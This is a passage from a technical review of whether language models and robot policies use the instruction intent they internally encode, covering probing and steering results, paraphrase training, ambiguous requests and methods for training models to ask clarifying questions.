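Kwon also looked at how the models replied to people who wanted recognition. Three of the six models often offered feedback anyway, respecting the sender's wish only 57% to 65% of the time. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time. A probe identified the intent with perfect accuracy in all six, so probe accuracy does not predict which models will act on the intent.

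To test whether the encoded intent could change the reply, Kwon added a vector to the activations while the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, u$$

Here $u$ is the direction the probe uses to separate the two intents, scaled to length 1, $n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, which respected the wish for recognition 65% of the time without any change.

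| Layer | Accuracy of the probe | Wish respected after adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

The probe decoded the intent perfectly at layer 24, but adding the vector at that layer had almost no effect. The vector worked only when added a few layers later. Kwon concludes that the model represents the intent before it uses it, but acknowledges that the same delay might occur for intents that models do act on.

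The evidence that this direction represents intent in particular is weaker. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector, so it changes the activations drastically. Kwon compared it with 48 random vectors of the same length in two Qwen models, counting how many of 24 replies switched between giving feedback and withholding it. The intent vector had a net effect of 14 replies in one model and 16 in the other, only one more in each than the strongest random vector. For support and help, some random vectors had a larger effect than the intent vector.

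The vector also made the two Qwen models withhold feedback from people who had asked for it, reducing the share who received it from about 80% to about 10%. This could be because the vector made the models treat everyone as wanting recognition, or because it simply suppressed feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation on the grounds that the vector is nearly at right angles to one fitted to the replies themselves. But with so few examples in so many dimensions, even two estimates of the same direction can be far apart.

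Whether a model uses what it encodes can also depend on the form of the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested models on questions about cause and effect whose answers contradict common sense. Probes recovered the right causal direction with at least 94% accuracy. The models nearly always chose correctly between options A and B, but often gave confident wrong answers when they had to answer yes or no.

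The gap is more consequential in robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed, changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach, and recorded which object the robot went for.

| Policy and setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
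| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Yet probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The probes read the activations at the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name, so their accuracy shows that the activations still contain the name, but not that the policy has connected it with the right object in the image. In the example Jiang and colleagues print, the instruction asks for barbecue sauce, but the attention from the name goes to the tomato sauce that the robot was originally supposed to fetch.

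Language still had some effect on the policies. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original simulated tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. But the scene mostly determined which object it chose. In the InstructMove experiments, by contrast, π0.5 had trained on scenes where only the instruction determined the target, and it reached a newly named object about as often as the original one. This suggests that the training data, more than the policy's design, determine whether the object's name controls the action.

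### Reading understanding from CoBoVLA's codes

CoBoVLA lets researchers see what a policy has extracted from an instruction without using a probe. Its later stages never receive the words, so the instruction can influence the robot only through the text encoder's six codes. A probe, by contrast, may find information that the rest of the model never uses.

Arora and colleagues compared the codes for all 4,092 LIBERO-Para paraphrases with those for the original instructions.

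| Codes produced by the text encoder | Paraphrases | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the right task | 3,459 | 91.0% |
| Any others | 633 | 27.2% |
| — those of a different task | 181 | 0.0% |
| — those of no known task | 417 | 32.9% |
| — the right ones plus an unnecessary second step | 35 | 100.0% |

The policy succeeded 91.4% of the time with the original sentences and did about as well with the right codes. When it received another task's codes, it carried out that task in 175 of 181 cases. For example, when "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in an instruction to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, the encoder usually produced the codes for putting the bowl on the plate, and the robot put it there.

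Arora and colleagues estimate that correct codes for all paraphrases would raise overall success from 81.1% to 91.3%. So nearly all of the loss from rewording comes from the text encoder, and developers could reduce it by training on more text. For ordinary policies, researchers would have to infer the source of the loss from probes and patching.

Five of the six codes describe the goal and one describes the object, so the instruction to put a bowl on the cabinet shares its goal codes with the instruction to put a wine bottle there. But a correct code shows only that the encoder matched a sentence to one of ten known tasks. The policy also succeeded a third of the time with codes that belonged to no known task, so a wrong code does not always indicate a misunderstanding.

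### Whether training forms a representation or connects one

Paraphrase training could help a model in two ways. It could teach the model to recognize an intent in wordings where it previously could not, in which case probes for that intent should become more accurate on held-out phrasings. Or the model may already recognize the intent, and training may only make the response depend on it more. Probe accuracy should then hardly change, but editing the encoded intent should have a larger effect on the response.

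Hardly anyone has compared a model's representations before and after paraphrase training. Sun and colleagues came close when they measured the distance between Flan-T5's representations of new and familiar instructions. These distances can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't show whether a probe could already read the task or whether the model used that information. A better experiment would probe and patch three versions of a model: the original, one trained further on the original wordings, and one trained on paraphrases. Li and colleagues produced such a set of robot policies.

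Research on other kinds of training mostly supports the second explanation. Kwon's probes identified the intent with 99% accuracy in the base versions of two models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2. They wrote 200 rewordings of each of several instructions, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. A linear probe identified the task more than 98% of the time in both versions. Unlike Kwon, they report no word-count baseline, and the probe may have relied on individual words, since most rewordings of the antonym task probably contain "antonym" or "opposite".

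Their patching results are more informative. They took the activations at the end of an instruction and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the adjective. In the 7-billion-parameter models, this made the correct answer more likely in the instruction-tuned versions than in the base version. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no clear pattern. Inserting activations at two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one layer at a time can underestimate how much a model uses an instruction.

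Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a base model can already represent the task, and that instruction tuning lets this representation select the computation that solves it. Their tracing method, which they could apply only to the smallest models, gives weak support for the second claim. They describe attention heads that are similar across tasks in early layers and different in later ones. But their published similarity scores compare two settings of the method rather than two tasks, and the base model shows much the same pattern.

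Training on narrow wordings can also stop a model from using its knowledge of synonyms in tasks, even when that knowledge remains intact. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) describes language models that learned household tasks in a text-based simulation by reinforcement learning, with instructions from a few fixed templates. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models could still match nearly 80% of paraphrased object names to the right object, about as many as before training, compared with 1.2% for guessing. But when the instructions used those paraphrased names, the models typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Recognizing a synonym in a direct question is not quite the same as using it during a task, but the result suggests that paraphrase training would mainly need to teach these models to apply knowledge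 they already have.

Training can also rearrange a representation without erasing it. Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a policy's activations the scene and the named object each explained beyond what the other did. For example, if the scene alone explains 30% and the two together explain 90%, the object's contribution is 60%. After ordinary fine-tuning on robot data, the object's contribution fell and the scene's rose, although probes could still identify both. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this shift caused the robots' mistakes.

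How large such a change appears depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, but the similarity fell as low as 0.56 when a second network broke the same activations down into thousands of separate features. A before-and-after study of paraphrase training that compared only the raw activations might therefore miss a real change.

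Some training does form new representations. CoBoVLA's codes did not exist until Arora and colleagues trained its text encoder on paraphrases, though they started from an encoder that others had already trained on large amounts of text and changed only its top layers. The sideboard example suggests that if an encoder has not learned that a word can refer to the cabinet, the rest of the policy has no correct representation to use, and the encoder still needs examples that teach it what the word means.

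## When the intended meaning is ambiguous

Paraphrase training assumes that the original instruction has one intent and that the developer knows it. Many requests don't meet this assumption. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a question-answering dataset. The dataset's annotators had marked 575 of these as ambiguous and rewritten them as 2,460 more specific questions, an average of 4.3 each.

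### Kinds of ambiguity

An *ambiguous sentence* has more than one reading, although its writer usually had one in mind. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's team or the women's. Su and Cardie list other common causes, such as a missing date ("Who was the president?"), a name that several people share, and an unclear scope. Someone who asks where the First World War was fought may want a continent or a single battle.

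An *underspecified request* is clear in what it says but leaves out something the response depends on. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who writes a long prompt for a travel assistant but never mentions visas. When a user asks for a week's itinerary in China, replies with and without a visa reminder both comply with the prompt, but the developer may have wanted only one of them.

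A user may also not have decided what they want. Someone who asks for the "best" way to Terminal B may never have considered whether saving twenty minutes is worth a train fare. There is then no settled intent to infer, so the most useful reply may be to describe both options. The studies of clarifying questions below leave this case out because their simulated users always know what they want.

People can disagree about whether two sentences ask for the same thing, even when each person finds both sentences clear. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a request can be ambiguous to one user and clear to another.

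### Disagreement over paraphrases

In Li and colleagues' robot study, one of the researchers rejected 32% of the paraphrases that a language model had approved. A paraphrase counted as equivalent only if a robot doing exactly what the original asked would also be doing exactly what the paraphrase asked. The researcher did not know which type of rewording each sentence belonged to, but did know the study's hypotheses, and recorded no reasons.

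The rejected paraphrases accounted for 43% of the test episodes with ordinary paraphrases on the Spatial suite, where the tasks differ only in which bowl the robot should move, and 21% on the Goal suite. The figure was 36% for sentences with typos and odd capitalization and 20% for sentences with synonyms. Typos rarely change what someone wants, so unless they made important words unreadable, the annotator probably applied a strict standard.

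The robots' behavior doesn't settle who was right. On the Goal suite, the rejected paraphrases lowered OpenVLA's success on the original task by 55.8 percentage points and the accepted ones by 31.8, as one would expect if the rejected ones asked for something else. But across all of OpenVLA's paraphrases, the drop in success had no correlation with the annotator's verdict, though it did correlate with the similarity of the sentence embeddings (0.47).

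People can also disagree about which rewordings are acceptable. Kunievsky and Evans's two raters gave the same verdict on 89% of 200 rewordings, but one rejected 5% of them and the other 9%, and they would have agreed on 87% by rejecting sentences at random at those rates. They agreed that most rewordings were fine, but hardly agreed on which ones weren't.

Ambiguity affects evaluation as well as training. Under Kunievsky and Evans's relaxed definition of intent comprehension, the same model can pass when one evaluator judges the prompts and fail when another does. Keeping only the paraphrases that everyone accepts would remove many errors, but also the borderline wordings that a model most needs to handle carefully.

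### Copying one reading onto twenty paraphrases

Suppose "What is the best way to Terminal B?" means "fastest" with probability 0.7 and "cheapest" with probability 0.3. An annotator reads it as "fastest" and writes "take the train". A program then produces 20 paraphrases and pairs each with the same response. The data now contain 21 examples that recommend the train, all based on one person's reading.

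Suppose a statistician wants to estimate what share of travellers mean "fastest" and starts by considering every share equally likely. After one such reading, the estimate would be (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 67%. Counting all 21 examples as independent readings would raise it to 22/23, or 96%, without any new evidence.

Training makes the same mistake. If the model gives the train a probability $p$ under every wording, its average logarithmic loss on these examples is $-\ln p$, which keeps falling until $p = 1$. Its expected loss with real travellers is

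$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39, more than twice as high.

Paraphrases don't necessarily distort the overall proportions. If ten similar requests each had their own annotator, about seven annotators would respond with the fastest route, and adding 20 paraphrases of each request would leave the share at 70%. But the data would contain ten independent readings rather than 210, so the standard error of that share would be about 14 percentage points rather than 3. A large model could also memorize the response to each request and predict it with certainty every time.

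The developer could avoid the false certainty, which comes from copying the response, by sending each of the 21 wordings to a different annotator. About 15 would choose the train and six the bus, and the training loss would be lowest near $p = 0.7$. A consistency penalty is compatible with this result, because a model that gives the train a 70% probability under every wording incurs no penalty.

The program that writes the paraphrases can also resolve the ambiguity without anyone noticing. If it replaces "best" with "quickest", the new sentence is clear and "take the train" answers it correctly, but training on the pair teaches the model that "best" means "quickest". If it writes "cheapest", the copied response is wrong. If the program and the annotator independently choose between two readings, each picking the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, their choices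 differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Showing the program the correct answer, as Choi did, makes such conflicts less likely but also makes the program more likely to write the annotator's reading into every paraphrase.

Back-translation, which Kunievsky and Evans used, carries a similar risk. In "Is this the right exit?", "right" can mean "correct" or "on the right-hand side". Chinese has different words for these meanings, so a translator has to choose one, and the translation back into English may be "Is this the correct exit?" An equivalence check could easily pass this sentence because it matches one of the original's readings. None of the paraphrase studies measured how often this happens.

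### What rewording cannot reveal

Even perfect paraphrases can't always show which intent is the right one. Suppose the train to Terminal B is free during the day, when it is both the fastest and the cheapest option, but not at night, when the free bus is cheaper. All of the airport's training conversations took place during the day. Let $f_A$ be a model that treats "best" as "fastest" and $f_B$ one that treats it as "cheapest". Both give the correct response $y_i$ to every training instruction $x_i$. If each paraphrase $x_{ik}$ preserves the request under both readings, then $f_A(x_{ik}) = f_B(x_{ik}) = y_i$, and so

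$$L_{\text{aug}}(f_A) = L_{\text{aug}}(f_B)$$

for any number of paraphrases. A developer could add a million rewordings without learning which model to prefer. Replacing "best" with "quickest" doesn't help either, because during the day both models recommend the train for that wording too.

A counterfactual example can distinguish the two models: if the same message arrives at night, $f_A$ recommends the train and $f_B$ the bus. An author who knows that travellers mean speed can write "take the train" as the correct response, which rules out $f_B$. Without that knowledge, the author can only guess, and a guess of "fastest" will be wrong for 30% of travellers. The author therefore needs to learn what travellers mean from the travellers themselves.

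D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described this problem for machine learning in general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models can behave very differently in use, even if only the random seed differed in training. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

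In the airport regression, relying on style lowered the error on familiar data, so removing that shortcut raised the error. By contrast, when several models fit equally well, choosing the right one need not reduce accuracy, but an ordinary test can't distinguish it from the others.

Models are also inconsistent when a prompt leaves out requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as writing product descriptions, and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for ones that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when a requirement was unstated.

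These guesses also changed when companies updated their models. In updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem for these models, since performance could fall by 19% as the number of stated requirements grew. Some of the requirements may not have been essential, because the researchers kept any that at least one of three annotators considered important.

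### Finding the examples that settle the question

If the training data fit several intents, a developer can look for the cases where those intents lead to different responses and ask people about them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) automates this for classifiers. In its example, all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a classifier could rely on either the animal or the background.

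Their method trains a network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head has to classify the training images correctly, but the heads must also make statistically independent predictions on a set of unlabeled images from the setting where the classifier will be used. The method requires independence rather than just disagreement because a second head could always give the opposite of the first head's answer on the new images while using the same feature. The developer then labels the images on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right. If one head relies on the animal and the other on the background, a single labeled picture of a cow in the desert can be enough to tell them apart.

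In tests where the shortcut matched the correct label in every training image, this method did better with four new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. However, it needs unlabeled examples in which the competing features predict different labels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* later found that methods of this kind are also highly sensitive to how the data are distributed. In the airport example, using this method would mean collecting messages sent at night, finding those for which one head recommends the train and the other the bus, and asking the travellers what they wanted.

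Language models can also learn to use such evidence in the prompt. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, distinguish an ambiguous task from a clear task with an ambiguous input. Deciding whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" is a clear task, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to complete it. In an ambiguous task, the instruction and examples fit more than one task.

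The AmbiBench benchmark labels sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor location, and a model has to work out which from further examples. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of showing which one determines the label, so five examples leave it ambiguous 1/16 of the time. Five rewordings of the duck sentence would always leave it ambiguous, because they all mention both the duck and the canyon.

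Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci, an early OpenAI model, on 272 sets of examples from four such tasks. On two new tasks, it did as well as OpenAI's best model at the time, which was trained with human feedback. Fine-tuning on similar sets in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance. The model apparently learned to resolve ambiguity only from ambiguous data. Paraphrase training doesn't provide such data when an annotator has already interpreted the requests.

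People sometimes resolve an ambiguity without evidence because they share an expectation. When Tamkin and colleagues removed the category from the instruction and gave only two examples, participants mostly guessed at random, but all of them answered correctly when the hidden feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. Negation seems to stand out to people, but the models did not show this tendency.

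### When asking beats guessing

Often the easiest way to learn what someone wants is to ask. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong guess about the "best" way to Terminal B and $c$ the cost of asking a question, in the same units. A model that guesses "fastest" is wrong 30% of the time, so its expected loss is $0.3L$. If the traveller's answer settles the matter, asking costs only $c$. The model should therefore ask when

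$$c < 0.3L$$

If a wrong guess is as bad as losing 20 minutes, guessing loses the equivalent of 6 minutes on average, so asking a question that takes half a minute is clearly worthwhile.

False certainty does harm when a model can ask what the user meant. A model that can only guess will recommend the train whether it puts the probability of "fastest" at 0.7 or 0.99. But a model that can ask, and puts it at 0.99, will estimate the expected loss from guessing at 0.01 × 20 minutes, or 12 seconds, and skip a half-minute question. If the correct probability is 0.7, that question would have saved the average traveller more than five minutes. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise finds that calibrated probabilities are key to judging when more information is worth getting.

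One mistake may be worse than the other. A hurried traveller sent to the bus might lose 20 minutes, while a thrifty one sent to the train loses the equivalent of 2. Guessing "fastest" then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes, so a question that takes half a minute is barely worth asking.

The rule also assumes that the traveller's reply is reliable. If the reply is right 90% of the time, asking still leaves an expected loss of $0.1L$, so it is worthwhile only if $c < 0.2L$. If the reply is right only 70% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the model could do as well by guessing "fastest" regardless. Travellers who haven't made up their minds may give replies this unreliable.

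Decision theorists call the benefit of asking the *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the general form for a language model. Let $b$ be the model's probabilities for the possible intents and $V(b)$ the expected benefit of its best action under them. If the user gives answer $y$ to question $q$, the probabilities change to $b_y$. The value of the question is

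$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

For the two readings of "best", $V(b)$ is $-0.3L$ before the question and zero after either answer, so the question has a value of $0.3L$. Dong, Hu and colleagues have the model estimate all the probabilities itself, imagine the possible answers to several questions, and ask the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking.

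They compared this with simpler rules, such as always asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The weakness of a fixed confidence threshold is that the right threshold changes with the stakes. In the two-reading example, the model should ask whenever its confidence is below $1 - c/L$.

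A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the response. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle, using a program to calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. During the day, the airport's model has no reason to ask what "best" means, since the train is the best choice under either meaning. A developer could not tell from these same conversations which reading was right, and a model trained only on them gets no practice with cases where it should ask.

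### Training models to ask

Without such training, models rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie gave ten models the 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when they had to judge ambiguity, but when they had to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. Giving the models retrieved Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them ask even less often.

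The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most models labeled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their success at recognizing ambiguity came from overusing that label. The prompts also included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning to teach models both when to ask and what to ask. In a typical example, a user wants to know a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. During training, GPT-4o played the user and knew which year the user meant. The reward for each conversation had three parts:

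- The model received a score for the accuracy of its final answer.
- It received 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and lost 0.3 for failing to ask. It also lost 0.3 for asking about a clear one.
- For each question, it received 0.3 times the increase in the log-probability that a fixed copy of the model gave to the correct answer once it had the user's reply.

If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.9, the log probability increases by ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, and the reward for the question is 0.24. A vague question gets no reward if its answer leaves the probability unchanged.

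The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on questions about financial documents. Accuracy measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Method | Accuracy | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
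| Fine-tuning on sample conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

When the untrained model could choose whether to ask a clarifying question, it asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning improved its answers but stopped it from asking at all, even though the sample conversations included clarifying questions. Only reinforcement learning produced a model that could tell reasonably well when to ask. But because just 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, at the rates in the table about 61% of that model's questions would go to users whose requests were already clear.

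The method also depends on labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear, and a fixed label can't reflect what a question or a mistake would cost a particular user. Berant and colleagues put these costs in the prompt. Their model can guess, list several readings with an answer to each, or ask. For each conversation it receives the reward

$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

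with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If asking would raise the expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when $\alpha$ is 2 but not when it is 20. Listing the readings is better than guessing if the gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of the extra words. At the airport, "The train is fastest and the bus is free" might do more for an undecided traveller than a question would.

Berant and colleagues generated many conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the possible readings, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the best examples of that sequence. Averaging over readings keeps the model from learning from lucky guesses. These are the results on the same kind of financial questions, averaged over several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

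| Strategy | Reward, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 42.4 | 56.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 45.5 | 46.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Reason about the costs, no training | 33.0 | 52.1 | 16% | 5% |
| Trained on the reward | 54.3 | 65.7 | 43% | 21% |

Always asking for clarification helped slightly with ambiguous requests but did more harm with clear ones. The trained model did better than every fixed strategy, though probably in part because training also improved its answers. Some of its questions about clear requests were harmless, since asking carried no penalty in a third of the conversations.

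Prompting alone was unreliable even with stronger models. On AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 50% when each question carried a 20-point penalty, which should have made it ask less often. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less often under the penalty, dropping from 34% to 22%, but it listed several interpretations so often that its reward was low.

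Developers could combine this kind of training with paraphrases. The correct response to "What is the best way to Terminal B?" could be to ask whether speed or price matters more, and every paraphrase that keeps the ambiguity could share that response. The same set would include counterfactual instructions that replace "best" with "fastest" or "cheapest", with the train and the bus as their respective answers. AmbigQA's ambiguous questions and their specific rewrites already have this structure. But developers would have to check the paraphrases more strictly than usual, because if "quickest" were included as a paraphrase of "best", the model would learn to ask travellers for a preference they had already stated.
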